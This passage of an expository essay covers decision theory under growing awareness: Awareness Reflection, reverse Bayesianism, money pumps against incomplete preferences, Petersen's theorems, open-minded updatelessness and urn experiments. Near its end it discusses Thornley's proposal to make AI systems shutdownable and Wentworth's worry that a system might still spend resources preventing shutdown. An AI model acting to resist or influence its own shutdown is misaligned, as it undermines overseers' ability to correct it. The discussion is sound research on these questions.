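The same four bets can also guarantee a loss for some sensible people. Suppose you expect to take a drug tonight that will convince you that you can fly. You shouldn't believe it now, but a bookmaker could exploit the difference between your present and future probabilities. Briggs explains in *Distorted Reflection* that such counterexamples to van Fraassen's rule are a problem for conditionalization too, because philosophers defend both with Dutch books over time. If these arguments support a false rule, it is unclear why anyone should trust them when they support a true one. The guaranteed loss shows that the agent's present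 and future probabilities don't fit together, but not which of them is wrong.

Steele and Stefánsson avoid the counterexamples by restricting the rule. Awareness must be the only thing that changes, which excludes drugs, new evidence, and experiences so disruptive that the agent no longer sees its future self as a better-informed version of itself. The agent must also be certain that nothing else will interfere, and it must give M a positive probability. If P(A | M) has no value, the bookmaker can't calculate the prices of his bets, and the agent doesn't violate the rule.

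These conditions rarely hold exactly, and one could argue that they never do, since an agent can't describe what it is going to discover. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the agent only needs to predict how the discovery will affect claims it already understands. The doctor can do this because she has a record of what happened to her earlier diagnoses. Someone facing a completely unfamiliar technology has no such record, so she will seldom get any guidance from the rule.

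The Dutch book also assumes that the agent knows its own probabilities. Zollman and Dorst examine an agent that will become certain of heads if a coin lands heads, but will keep its probability of heads at 0.5 if the coin lands tails. The agent now gives heads a probability of 0.5 and expects to give it 0.75 tomorrow, which violates Reflection. A bookmaker pays the agent $0.50 for a ticket that pays him $1 if the coin lands heads. Tomorrow, if the agent still prices such tickets at $0.50, he sells it two at that price. The agent loses $0.50 whichever way the coin lands.

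The agent still gives heads 0.5 only if the coin landed tails, so it could protect itself by noticing that it does. An agent that can't observe its own probabilities may not realize that the coin landed tails, but the bookmaker can infer this from the agent's prices. Zollman and Dorst show that if the bookmaker must fix all his offers in advance, he can't guarantee a profit against such an agent. The agent could also satisfy Reflection by ignoring the result when the coin lands heads, but it would then make worse decisions. Zollman and Dorst leave open which version of the betting story is the right test. The question matters for any agent, human or artificial, whose probabilities show only in its choices.

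### Keeping the average without keeping the ratios

Suppose you are deciding whether to go to the beach. You assign probability 0.4 to sunny weather, 0.4 to cloudy weather, and 0.2 to some kind of weather you haven't thought of. You expect to work out soon what the third kind is, and you think this will change your view of the other two in one of two equally likely ways.

| | Sunny | Clouded | Something else |
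|---|---|---|---|
| If the discovery favors sun | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| If the discovery favors cloud | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average, and your present probabilities | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

You satisfy Awareness Reflection, because each average equals your present probability. But you are certain to violate reverse Bayesianism. You now think sun and cloud equally likely, and you know that you will soon think one of them three times as likely as the other.

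The four bets can't exploit you if you plan consistently. In that case, you already give sunny weather a probability of 0.6 on the assumption that the discovery will favor sun, so the bookmaker has to sell and buy back at the same price. Your plan has the same form as conditionalizing on which way your awareness grows. *The (Relevant) Logic of Scientific Discovery* includes a theorem that a bettor who announces conditionalization and sticks to it can't face a Dutch book on any finite set of bets.

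Anyone who plans to follow reverse Bayesianism also satisfies Awareness Reflection. Discovering the missing weather only refines the catch-all, so all three probabilities would stay the same, and so would their averages. Awareness Reflection is therefore the weaker rule, and this Dutch book supports only that rule. Steele and Stefánsson count this, along with the counterexamples, as a reason to doubt that reverse Bayesianism is a general requirement.

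The difference can affect what you do. If you care only about averages, you will act like someone who expects no change. But if you dislike being unsure what you will believe, you may stay at home rather than risk reaching the beach just as you become three times as confident of cloud as of sun.

### Paying to restrict one's later choices

Steele and Stefánsson extend the idea from probabilities to preferences. Under Preference Awareness Reflection, if you predict that only your awareness will grow, you should not predict that you will rank two actions differently afterwards.

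Suppose the beach is now worth 10 to you and staying at home 8, but you predict that the beach will be worth only 5 once you have identified the missing weather. You would then stay at home, which you now consider worse by 2, so you should be willing to pay up to 2 for a commitment that forces you to go. If you pay 1, you end up at the beach but 1 poorer, although you could have gone for free if you hadn't expected to change your mind.

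This isn't a Dutch book, and paying to restrict your own choices can be sensible. Steele and Stefánsson's example is a father who has a vasectomy while he still remembers the sleepless nights, because he expects to forget them and want another child. He is protecting a decision he made with more vivid information from a later self who will have less. In the beach example, by contrast, you would be paying to act on a narrower view of the possibilities than you will soon have. That seems irrational, as long as your basic values stay the same. It is hard to be sure in advance that they will, because a change in values can look just like a finer description of the outcomes, as it does with the holidaymaker.

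"Predict" here means taking the average of your possible future values, weighted by probability, so you can obey the rule while thinking that you will probably change your mind. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the beach will seem worth 7 after the discovery and a 40% chance that it will seem worth 14.5. The average is 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 14.5 = 10, its present value. You will probably prefer to stay at home, which is worth 8, but you have no reason to commit to the beach now, because waiting and then choosing has an expected value of 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 14.5 = 10.6.

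The rule also affects how we should describe the policymaker who refuses to try cooling the planet because she fears unknown side effects. We can't explain her refusal by saying that she values the project now but expects to value it less when she knows more. If she expects that, the rule requires her to value it less now. Steele and Stefánsson see this as a further reason to include a catch-all in her table.

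### Six arguments for conditionalization

Awareness Reflection concerns what an agent expects before a discovery. Pettigrew asks what it should do afterwards, by taking six arguments for conditionalization and applying them to growing awareness. When the agent learns ordinary evidence, all six support the same rule. When its awareness grows, they support three different ones:

- Anything Goes places no restriction on the new probabilities.
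- The Weak Reflection Principle requires the agent's old probabilities to be a weighted average of the new ones it might adopt under its plan.
- Conservatism requires it to keep every old probability unchanged.

| Argument | What it judges | By what measure | Rule it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | A plan for revising, using the old probabilities | Practical value | Anything Goes |
| Greaves and Wallace | A plan for revising, using the old probabilities | Accuracy | Anything Goes |
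| Lewis | The old probabilities and the plan together | Losses on bets | Weak Reflection Principle |
| Briggs and Pettigrew | The old probabilities and the plan together | Accuracy | Weak Reflection Principle |
| Gallow | The new probabilities, using the old ones | Accuracy | Conservatism for refinement, Anything Goes for expansion |
| Practical version of Gallow's | The new probabilities, using the old ones | Practical value | Conservatism for refinement, Anything Goes for expansion |

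Peter Brown proved that conditionalization is the plan with the highest expected value. The tenant, for example, gave probabilities of 0.4 to renovation, 0.1 to a rent rise without renovation, and 0.5 to neither. If she plans to conditionalize, she will buy if she learns that the landlord will renovate, and rent otherwise. This plan has an expected value of 0.4 × 60 + 0.1 × 30 + 0.5 × 90 = 72, compared with 66 for renting whatever she learns.

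She could do this sum because each of her states specified what she would learn. Her states don't specify whether she will think of a sale, so she can't calculate the value of a plan for what to do if she thinks of one. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace's version, which replaces practical value with accuracy, has the same limitation.

Planning for a discovery may also seem impossible, since an agent makes the discovery as soon as it considers it. Pettigrew thinks we can avoid this problem by treating the plan as a disposition to revise in a certain way, or as a means of judging a revision afterward. But neither solves the problem of the missing values. We could extend the agent's old probabilities to cover all the ways its awareness might grow, and the argument would then support Conservatism. Pettigrew objects that this assumes the conclusion, that the agent should judge its new probabilities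 from the standpoint of the old ones.

**Judging the old probabilities and the plan together.** David Lewis's argument uses a Dutch book. Suppose the tenant gives a rent rise a probability of 0.4 but would lower this to 0.3 or less after every discovery she might make. A bookmaker can sell her a $1 bet on a rise for $0.40 and later buy it back for at most $0.30, so she is sure to lose at least $0.10. To avoid such a loss, she must plan so that her old probability falls within the range of her possible new ones. The Weak Reflection Principle states this condition for all her probabilities at once. Briggs and Pettigrew show that if she violates it, another set of old and new probabilities would have been more accurate in every state.

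The principle is weaker than Awareness Reflection because it allows any weights, even ones that don't match how likely the agent thinks each future is. Suppose you think Jan is equally likely to be on the left or the right. You plan to lower your probability that Jan is on the left to 5/12 if you learn that the left divides into socialists and communists, and to raise it to 7/12 if you learn that the right divides into social and fiscal conservatives. Neither change is justified, but the principle allows the plan because the two new probabilities average to 1/2.

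If we use plans only to judge a revision after the fact, the principle excludes hardly anything. Suppose your probability for the left jumps from 1/2 to 0.9. We can always imagine a plan that would have taken you to 0.1 after some other discovery, and the two average to 1/2.

**Judging the new probabilities directly.** Dmitri Gallow's argument asks which new probabilities the old ones expect to be most accurate. Suppose you give the claim that Jan is a liberal 1/3, and then learn that there are two kinds of liberal. We can measure inaccuracy by the square of the distance between your probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if Jan is a liberal and 0 if not. By your old probabilities, staying at 1/3 has an expected inaccuracy of

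1/3 × (2/3)² + 2/3 × (1/3)² ≈ 0.22

Giving each of the four positions a quarter moves your probability to 1/2, which has an expected inaccuracy of 0.25. You have learned nothing that rules out a state, so the argument requires you to stay at 1/3. Pettigrew thinks equal quarters are reasonable and concludes that the argument rules out too much. The argument doesn't establish anything about an expansion, because your old probabilities don't cover every possibility and can't be used to calculate an expected inaccuracy.

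Pettigrew's solution is that you are bound by your old probabilities only while you still see the world through them. You may stop doing so when you discover a new possibility and realize that you would now have different probabilities if you had known of it from the start. Learning that Jan might be a leftist undermines your probabilities about Jan's politics, but not those about how many white rhinos are left in the wild. New evidence undermines old probabilities less often, because you have usually considered in advance that you might receive it.

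He adds that no norm determines when you should stop relying on your old probabilities. This is the least convincing part of his account. If you can abandon your probabilities whenever a discovery unsettles you, the arguments restrict only people who were going to keep theirs anyway. The test he describes seems able to serve as a norm, since people can be right or wrong about whether a new possibility would have changed their earlier reasoning.

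Pettigrew also considers the objection that changing your mind without evidence is always a mistake. Suppose you give rain a probability of 0.4 today and 0.6 tomorrow. Your total inaccuracy will be 0.52 whether or not it rains, while giving 0.5 on both days would have made it 0.50. Pettigrew replies that by tomorrow you can no longer choose 0.5 for both days, and neither staying at 0.4 nor moving to 0.6 is certain to be better. The tenant is in a similar position after she hears about the sale. She can't get her $1 back, and at a price of $0.80, selling the bet is as good as keeping it.

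### Opponents who choose what to reveal

The bookmaker told the tenant about the sale because he could profit from telling her, but people can also profit by staying silent. Halpern and Piermont model a seller who can disclose a rating to a buyer. A buyer who knows that ratings exist will assume that a silent seller is no better than average, so better sellers will disclose. This lowers the average among the remaining sellers, so more of them disclose, until only the worst have nothing to gain by disclosing. But a buyer who has never heard of ratings infers nothing from a seller's silence.

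Suppose goods come in five equally common qualities, worth 1 to 5. The unaware buyer will pay 3 to a silent seller. Sellers of quality 4 and 5 disclose their ratings, while the others stay silent. The silent sellers' goods are worth 2 on average, so she loses an average of 1 per purchase and may never find out why. Li, Peitz and Zhao find that a monopolist becomes less likely to disclose information as the share of unaware consumers grows. More precise targeting leads to more disclosure, because the firm can then inform the aware consumers without alerting the others.

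*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* analyzes which possibilities a contractor will mention to an inexperienced client. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a homeowner thinks a renovation will cost the contractor either $10,000 or $14,000, and offers $14,000. If old wiring raises his cost to $18,000, he has to tell her about wiring or turn down the job. A contractor with lower costs may mention wiring too, hoping for a higher price. But if a new technique has cut his costs to $6,000, he will keep quiet about it and make $8,000.

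In the paper's model, when the client is unaware only of higher costs, every contractor with those costs reveals them. If there are three possible cost levels, contractors with lower costs also reveal the higher ones, but with more levels some may prefer not to. When she is unaware only of lower costs, no contractor tells her about them. A client who relies on contractors for her discoveries will therefore hear only about reasons to pay more. If she realizes this, each discovery also gives her evidence about the contractor's motives. Awareness Reflection then doesn't apply, because more than her awareness has changed.

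An agent can partly protect itself by asking why someone wants to trade. *Unawareness, beliefs, and speculative trade* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2013) studies traders who differ in awareness but whose beliefs derive from the same prior probabilities. Such traders may bet against each other, but they can't both strictly prefer the trade while this is common certainty, meaning that both are certain of it, certain that the other is certain, and so on. *Speculative Trade under Unawareness* (Meier and Schipper, 2014) extends the result to infinitely many states and points out that even a tiny transaction cost therefore rules out such bets.

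The tenant was indifferent to paying $1 for a bet she thought certain to return $1, so a one-cent fee would have stopped her. The bookmaker could have tempted her by charging $0.99. But if she had known he was eager to sell what looked like a certain dollar for $0.99, she should have wondered what possibility he had thought of that she hadn't.

An opponent can do much more damage to an agent that sets its probabilities by counting the possibilities it knows. Suppose the agent knows three political positions Jan might hold, conservative, liberal and centrist, and gives each a probability of 1/3. The opponent pays the agent $0.33 for a bet that returns $1 if Jan is a conservative. He then lists five kinds of conservative, making seven positions in all, and the agent raises the probability that Jan is a conservative to 5/7. It buys the bet back for $0.71, losing $0.38. Next the opponent lists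 five kinds of liberal and five kinds of centrist. Five of the fifteen positions are now conservative, so the probability returns to 1/3 and he can repeat the trades with finer distinctions.

He can repeat this for as long as he can invent labels, so this agent is as exploitable as one with cyclic preferences. It would lose even if it knew the plan, unless it changed its method. Every step is a refinement, so an agent that followed reverse Bayesianism would keep the probability of a conservative at 1/3 throughout and lose nothing.

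## Planning with incomplete preferences and unforeseen options

An agent with sensible probabilities can still lose money because of its preferences. The relevant case is a preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. No utility function can represent such a gap, so if capable agents can keep their gaps without needless losses, the coherence argument fails for them.

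### The money pump for Completeness

Suppose a woman owns a violin and has no preference between keeping it and trading it for a certain motorbike. If she still has no preference when we add $10 to the violin, her preferences have a gap. A large enough improvement can still close the gap, and she would surely choose the violin if it came with a million dollars.

This small-improvement test can mislead. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cares only about taste. The drinker can't tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, but prefers three lumps to one. The drinker is indifferent in the first two comparisons, so these preferences are complete, but they violate Transitivity. The test wrongly suggests a gap between one lump and two, because improving one lump to three still doesn't make the drinker prefer it to two. In *Small amendment arguments*,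 Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out the exact conditions under which such tests reveal incompleteness.

Forcing the violinist to choose would be even more misleading. On Monday she might pick the motorbike over the violin plus $10, and on Tuesday she might pick the violin alone over the motorbike. If we record these choices as preferences and add that she prefers the violin plus $10 to the violin alone, we get a cycle, although she has done nothing inconsistent. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* likewise points out that forced choices can make a fully rational person look less than rational.

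The money pump uses three options:

- A is the violin.
- A-minus is the violin with $10 less in her pocket.
- B is the motorbike.

She prefers A to A-minus and has a gap between B and each of the others. A dealer offers her the motorbike for the violin, and she may accept. He then offers to return the violin for the motorbike and $10, and she may accept that too. If she accepts both, she ends up with A-minus when she could have kept A. She knew about both offers from the start and never acted against a preference, but she followed a dominated strategy.

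The pump works only if she accepts the second trade, which her preferences permit but do not require. If she refuses, the dealer will have swapped a motorbike for a violin, which he might not have wanted to do. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing and accepts that it is not a plausible way to exploit anyone.

### Thornley's policy

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley proposes a simple defense, which is never to choose an option you like less than one you have already turned down. Once the violinist has given up A for B, this policy rules out A-minus, so she keeps B, the motorbike. She loses nothing by her own standards, because she doesn't prefer A-minus to B.

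Thornley also argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against a preference. The proof has three assumptions:

- The agent's strict preferences are transitive.
- It knows in advance which trades it will be offered.
- It can use backward induction, which means predicting its later choices and taking them into account now.

Suppose an agent turns down A to choose between C and D later. The policy would force it to act against a preference if it ruled out C for being worse than A and left only D, which the agent likes less than C. But then D is also worse than A, by transitivity, and an agent that foresaw both options would have taken A. So an agent that meets the three assumptions never gets into this position. Thornley says the proof is easy to extend to longer series of choices.

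### When the offers come as a surprise

An agent that keeps making discoveries can't know every trade in advance. The table shows how three surprises affect the violinist if she follows Thornley's policy, compared with a maximizer. The maximizer is an agent with complete preferences that values the motorbike at 12, the violin at 10 and the violin minus $10 at 9.

| Surprise | Violinist | Maximizer |
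|---|---|---|
| After the swap, the dealer offers the violin back for the motorbike and $10 | Refuses, because she turned down the violin | Refuses, because 12 is more than 9 |
| After handing over the violin, the agent learns that the motorbike has been sold, and the dealer returns the violin less a $10 fee | Left with A-minus | Left with A-minus |
| Before any swap, a rival offers $50 for a promise not to deal with the dealer. The agent accepts, then learns that the dealer would have given it the motorbike and $500 | Wishes she had refused | Wishes it had refused |

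In the first row, the policy works although she didn't foresee the offer. She only has to remember that she turned down the violin.

In the second row, both agents lose $10 because they didn't know that the motorbike might be sold. A maximizer that valued the violin above the motorbike would have refused the swap and lost nothing. But if it had started with the motorbike, it would have swapped it for the violin, and it could have lost $10 in the same way if the dealer had sold the violin and returned the motorbike. No ranking of the two protects an agent in both cases, so the loss is no reason to have complete preferences. The third row resembles a case in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023), where an agent takes one path and then discovers that the other led to something better. Petersen also attributes this outcome to the agent's unawareness, since complete preferences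 wouldn't have helped.

The proof needs foresight only to ensure that the policy permits at least one option. Suppose the policy permits option E but forbids option F, because F is worse than something the agent turned down. If the agent preferred F to E, then by transitivity E would also be worse than the option it turned down, and the policy would forbid E too. So even after a surprise, an agent with transitive preferences can follow the policy without acting against them, as long as the policy permits at least one option. That condition fails when the motorbike has been sold, because only A-minus is left and the policy forbids it. The obvious amendment is for the agent to ignore the policy in such cases and take any option that isn't worse than any other still available.

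The need for memory is a disadvantage. If the violinist forgot that she had ever owned the violin, she might pay $10 to get it back. A computer program that starts afresh with each offer would have the same problem. An agent with complete and transitive preferences doesn't need memory to avoid this loss. It gives up the violin only if it likes the motorbike at least as much, so it must prefer keeping the motorbike to paying $10 to get the violin back.

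A discovery may also change how the agent should evaluate an option it turned down. Suppose the violinist learns after the swap that her old violin had woodworm, and that the dealer has treated it. The violin he is now offering for $10 may be better than the one she gave up. If she still thinks of it as A-minus, she will refuse a good offer. She should apply the policy to the options as she now understands them.

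### A pump that forces the agent to pay

Gustafsson's main argument for Completeness uses a longer money pump. The violinist knows that the dealer will make up to four offers and will leave as soon as she accepts one.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps the violin and pays $10 | Offer 2 |
| 2 | Keeps the violin and pays $20 | Offer 3 |
| 3 | Gets the motorbike for the violin | Offer 4 |
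| 4 | Gets the motorbike for the violin and $10 | Keeps the violin and pays nothing |

Assume that a difference of $20 is too small to close her gap. Gustafsson argues that she should follow a rule of precaution: don't go on if going on might leave you with something worse than you can have now and can't leave you with anything better. She then reasons backward:

- At offer 4 she has no preference, so she might pay $10 for the motorbike.
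- Refusing offer 3 might therefore leave her with the motorbike and $10 less, and can't get her anything she prefers to the motorbike. So she would accept offer 3.
- At offer 2 she is in effect choosing between the violin less $20 and the motorbike. She has no preference, so she might pay the $20.
- Refusing offer 1 might therefore cost her $20, and can't get her anything she prefers to the violin less $10. So she pays the $10.

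This time her preferences and the rule of precaution force her to lose money, although she could have kept the violin for free by refusing all four offers. Someone who never looked ahead would avoid this loss, because she would see no reason to pay $10 for a violin she already owned.

Thornley's policy would protect the violinist here too. By offer 4 she would have turned down the motorbike for free, so she wouldn't pay $10 for it. By offer 2 she would have turned down the violin less $10, so she wouldn't pay $20. If she refuses the first offer, she is therefore sure to end up with either the violin or the motorbike at no cost, so she has no reason to pay as a precaution.

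Gustafsson considers a similar defense, the Conservative Approach, under which agents follow the plan they adopted unless they prefer to abandon it. He admits that this would defeat his pump if rationality required it, but he denies that it does. Suppose the violinist planned to refuse everything and has reached offer 4. She ruled out paying for the motorbike only because she could have had it for free, and that is no longer possible. Gustafsson holds that a rational choice depends only on what the agent can still reach, a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability. The missed chance of a free motorbike is therefore irrelevant, and he sees nothing irrational in paying.

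This is a fair objection to Thornley's policy as a requirement of rationality, but it does not help much in predicting how AI systems will behave. If paying is merely permissible at offer 4, then so is refusing. The agent has to choose between them somehow, and following the policy saves money. A training process that penalized losses would tend to favor agents that followed it.

Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity all assume Completeness. If the argument for Completeness fails, they don't work against an agent with incomplete preferences.

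### Choices that depend on history

Under Thornley's policy, two agents with the same preferences and the same options may choose differently. If the violinist has just given up the violin, she will keep the motorbike when the dealer offers A-minus, but her sister, who won an identical motorbike in a raffle, might accept the same offer.

This looks like the sunk-cost fallacy, but it may not be a mistake. *Choices without preferences* (2025), a paper in *Psychological Review*, develops a rational analysis of choice with incomplete preferences and uses it to help explain several supposed errors. These include the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to stick with the status quo, and the endowment effect, in which people demand more for something they own than they would pay to get it. If an agent's preferences don't determine a choice, the agent can base the choice on its history without making anything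 worse by its own standards.

A further worry is that the policy in effect completes the agent's preferences. After the first swap, the violinist will always choose the motorbike over A-minus, as she would if she preferred the motorbike. Bales, who suspects that the pump succeeds, defines preferences by how an agent is disposed to choose. But the violinist's disposition depends on what she has turned down. If she had started with the motorbike and swapped it for the violin, she would refuse to take back the motorbike less $10. No single ranking of violins and motorbikes fits both refusals unless it puts the two within $10 of each other, and such a ranking wrongly implies that a $20 bonus on either side would settle her choice.

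### Whether agents would complete their own preferences

The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with incomplete preferences would benefit from completing them. In their example, John and David share a pizza, and each can veto any change of topping. These are some of their utilities:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
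| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

Suppose there is an even chance that they will have mushroom and be offered anchovy, and an even chance that they will have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. (The chances are invented.) Before they know which, they can compare four plans by their expected utilities:

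| Plan | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accept both swaps | 2.5 | 2 |
| Accept only mushroom for anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Accept only anchovy for pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |

They use their vetoes to refuse both swaps. If they sign a contract giving up their vetoes, they will accept both swaps, and each of them will do better on average. The chance of anchovy stays the same, and the chance of mushroom becomes a chance of pepperoni.

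A simple contract doesn't always work. If the chance of having mushroom is only 20%, accepting both swaps lowers David's expected utility from 2.6 to 2.2. Wentworth and Lorell propose randomizing instead. If John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability 1/4, David's expected utility rises to 2.8 and John's rises from 1.2 to 1.4. They conclude that an agent with such gaps in its preferences has an incentive to make commitments or modify itself until it has a single utility function.

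They point out that the argument assumes John and David agree about which offers are likely. An agent that is still making discoveries may get this wrong. If they turn out to always have anchovy, the contract lowers David's expected utility from 3 to 2.75 and gives him nothing in return. If the shop adds a new topping, the contract doesn't cover it, so John and David may have new gaps to close. Wentworth and Lorell suggest committing to a policy that allows for updating instead of a fixed set of preferences. That would help with new information about familiar offers, but the policy can't include terms for a topping nobody has thought of.

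The table also shows why the conclusion doesn't follow even when the agent knows all the offers. Refusing both swaps is a dominated plan, but none of the other three plans is better than another for both David and John. An agent can reject the dominated plan and still have no preference among the rest. An agent that compared whole plans would not need a contract. Wentworth and Lorell's agent needs one because it keeps what it has whenever it lacks a preference.

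### Petersen's theorems

Petersen turns this way of planning into a formal rule. The agent discards any plan still open to it that it likes less than another open plan. Among those left, it avoids any that it likes less than a plan it could have followed earlier. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or gives up a sure gain in any finite series of choices whose structure it knows.

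The result covers naive agents, which make a new plan at every step; sophisticated agents, which predict their own later choices; and resolute agents, which adopt a plan at the start and follow it to the end. It also holds when chance affects the outcome, although for naive agents the probability of an event must not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. Preferences don't have to be transitive, as long as no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference. A later version, *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, is forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*.

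Petersen then asks whether following the rule gradually completes an agent's preferences, a process he calls trammelling. In the comments on Petersen's post, Wentworth suggested that it happens at once, with the agent picking a plan at the start and then behaving as if its preferences were complete. This matters for Thornley's proposal to make AI systems easier to shut down. He would give a system no preference between being shut down sooner and later, so that it won't spend resources on pressing the shutdown button or preventing it from being pressed. Wentworth feared that a system that had settled on a plan might still spend resources this way.

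Petersen replied that one choice doesn't reveal a preference. An agent that picks B over A today may pick A tomorrow, in which case someone who had inferred a preference for B would have predicted wrongly. But he agreed that preferential gaps alone don't make a system safe to shut down, and said Thornley's proposal includes other requirements.

In the pizza example, every undominated plan maximizes some weighted average of David's and John's utilities. Accepting both swaps is best if David and John count equally, and each of the other undominated plans is best if one of them counts for much more. Someone who knew which plan the agent had chosen could therefore use a utility function to predict the rest of its behavior under that plan, but the same function might fail the next time the agent had to choose a plan.

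Petersen's analysis of unforeseen options assumes no chance events. If the agent discovers new paths to familiar outcomes, its choice remains as open as before. If it discovers new outcomes, the rule can force it to choose one option over another even though it has no preference between them. This happens to the violinist when the dealer unexpectedly offers A-minus and she has to keep the motorbike.

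Petersen shows that this has a limit. Suppose options fall into classes, and the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. Then its choice always stays open among at least as many options as there are classes. For example, if the options are violins, motorbikes and pianos at various prices, the best of each kind would remain open.

But few ordinary gaps fit this description. The violinist can compare her violin with the same violin plus a million dollars, and she can compare that package with the motorbike. Petersen's assumption then implies that she can compare the violin with the motorbike, but she can't. A weaker result does apply to her. Whatever she discovers, she remains free to choose among available options that she can't compare with one another, provided that she knows of nothing better than any of them.

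### The costs of having gaps and of closing them

Incomplete preferences create a problem even for an agent that plans well. Suppose you have no preference among two apples, two oranges, and a bag containing one slightly bruised apple and one slightly bruised orange. A coin flip between the two apples and the two oranges gives you, on average, one unbruised apple and one unbruised orange. If you judge gambles by such averages, you will prefer the coin flip to the bag. But however the coin lands, you will get something you don't prefer to the bag.

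This violates Negative Dominance, the principle that you should prefer one gamble to another only if you prefer some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that this principle conflicts with the Independence axiom when preferences are incomplete. An agent with complete preferences can satisfy both. The violation is strange, but it is not a sure loss, so it does little to support the coherence argument.

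Filling the gaps in an agent's preferences also takes a lot of computation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a result by Camara (2022) that for a large class of utility functions, no agent can tractably compute choices that comply with the axioms of rationality. An agent with such a utility function must either settle for approximately maximizing it, or keep to the axioms and give up even approximately good results.

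Bales adds that the protection may not be worth much. Fraudsters rely on false information, investors on knowing more than others, and employers on economic power, and all of these work even on someone with perfectly coherent preferences. The effort of making preferences coherent could instead go into learning how financial markets work, for example. This argument is particularly strong for an agent with growing awareness. The violinist would have saved $10 by spending an hour asking whether the motorbike was still for sale, but might have saved nothing by spending it ranking the motorbike against her violin.

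### Commitments made before a discovery

Thornley's policy uses the agent's past to settle choices that its preferences leave open. Some agents go further and stick to a plan even when they would now prefer to abandon it. Writers on AI call an agent updateless if it follows the policy that looked best from its starting point, whatever it learns later. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé and colleagues, 2023) is about what such an agent should do when it discovers a possibility it hadn't considered.

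Their example is a game of Chicken, in which Alice and another driver head toward each other and each can swerve or dare to drive on. The other driver moves first and can perfectly predict how Alice will respond. With invented numbers, Alice gets 10 if she dares and he swerves, 2 if she swerves and he dares, and −30 if they crash.

If Alice decides only after seeing his move, she will swerve whenever he dares, since 2 is better than −30. He can predict this, so he will dare. If she has committed to daring whatever happens, he will predict that and swerve, and she will get 10. So it is better to commit, and to do so before anyone else does. Macé and colleagues worry that a race to commit first could lead early AI systems to make commitments before they have thought of everything relevant.

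Suppose that Alice has not thought of a reckless driver, who dares whatever she does. If *c* is the probability that she is facing one, a commitment to dare has an expected value of

10 × (1 − *c*) − 30 × *c* = 10 − 40*c*

A policy of swerving when he dares is worth 2 against either kind of driver, so she should commit to daring only if *c* is below 0.2. She is unaware of reckless drivers, so she acts as if *c* were zero and commits to daring. Then she sees the other driver dare, which she had thought impossible, and realizes that he may be reckless.

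A closed-minded agent would ignore the discovery and crash. Sometimes it could not even follow its plan, for example if it discovered a rule that made the planned action impossible. Macé and colleagues propose that Alice should be open-minded. She asks what probability she should have given to a reckless driver at the start, if she had thought of one, and then follows the policy that would have been best at the start given that probability.

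| Probability she should have given to a reckless driver | Value of always daring | Value of swerving if he dares | What she does now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 2 | Dares |
| 0.3 | −2 | 2 | Swerves |
| 0.5 | −10 | 2 | Swerves |

Open-mindedness corrects for the missing hypothesis, but the top row shows how limited this remedy is. A driver who could predict that Alice would dare would have swerved, so if he has dared, he must be reckless. Alice can work this out, but she is still updateless, so she follows the policy that was best from the starting point, drives on and crashes.

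Her decision also depends on a probability that the proposal does not specify. Macé and colleagues mention several ways to choose it, including giving both kinds of driver equal probability, but don't commit to one. Reverse Bayesianism wouldn't determine the probability either.

Open-mindedness can also leave an agent open to exploitation. Suppose Alice would assign a probability of 0.3 to reckless drivers if she thought of them. An ordinary driver who can predict this will dare on purpose, so that she thinks of them and swerves. Against him she gets 2, while a closed-minded agent would have got 10. Macé and colleagues also define a version that returns to its earlier policy whenever changing it would let someone exploit the agent this way. That version dares, and its expected value at 0.3 is −2. They show that no policy can always be both the best from the starting point and safe from such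 exploitation, and they prefer the policy that is best from the starting point. This seems right for Alice, who gives up 8 against an ordinary driver to avoid losing 32 against a reckless one.

An open-minded agent might still choose to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues note that other agents may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. An AI system in a commitment race could then have a reason to stop responding to discoveries while it still had many to make.

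## Testing people and AI systems

Reverse Bayesianism began as a rule for ideal agents, but it also predicts how people revise their beliefs when something unexpected happens. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2021) tested this prediction with two urn experiments in *Reverse Bayesianism: Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events*.

### Urns with a surprise

The first experiment had 344 participants at Heidelberg and Karlsruhe. An urn held 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190, though participants didn't know these numbers. They watched 20 draws, with each ball going back into the urn, and then estimated the probability of each prize. The experimenters then drew one ball from a second urn, revealing a new prize of either 15 or 375 tokens, and emptied all of that urn's 15 balls into the first urn. Participants then estimated the probabilities of all three prizes.

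The true probabilities of the two old prizes fell from 40% and 60% to 32% and 48%, which kept their ratio at two to three, and the new prize had a probability of 20%.

A method devised by Edi Karni gave participants a reason to state their probabilities honestly. A computer draws a random percentage. If it is higher than the probability a participant stated, she gets a lottery with the drawn percentage as her chance of winning. Otherwise, she wins if the event she was asked about happens. If she thinks the event is 40% likely but states 60%, and the computer draws 50%, she wins only if the event happens, although the lottery would have given her a better chance.

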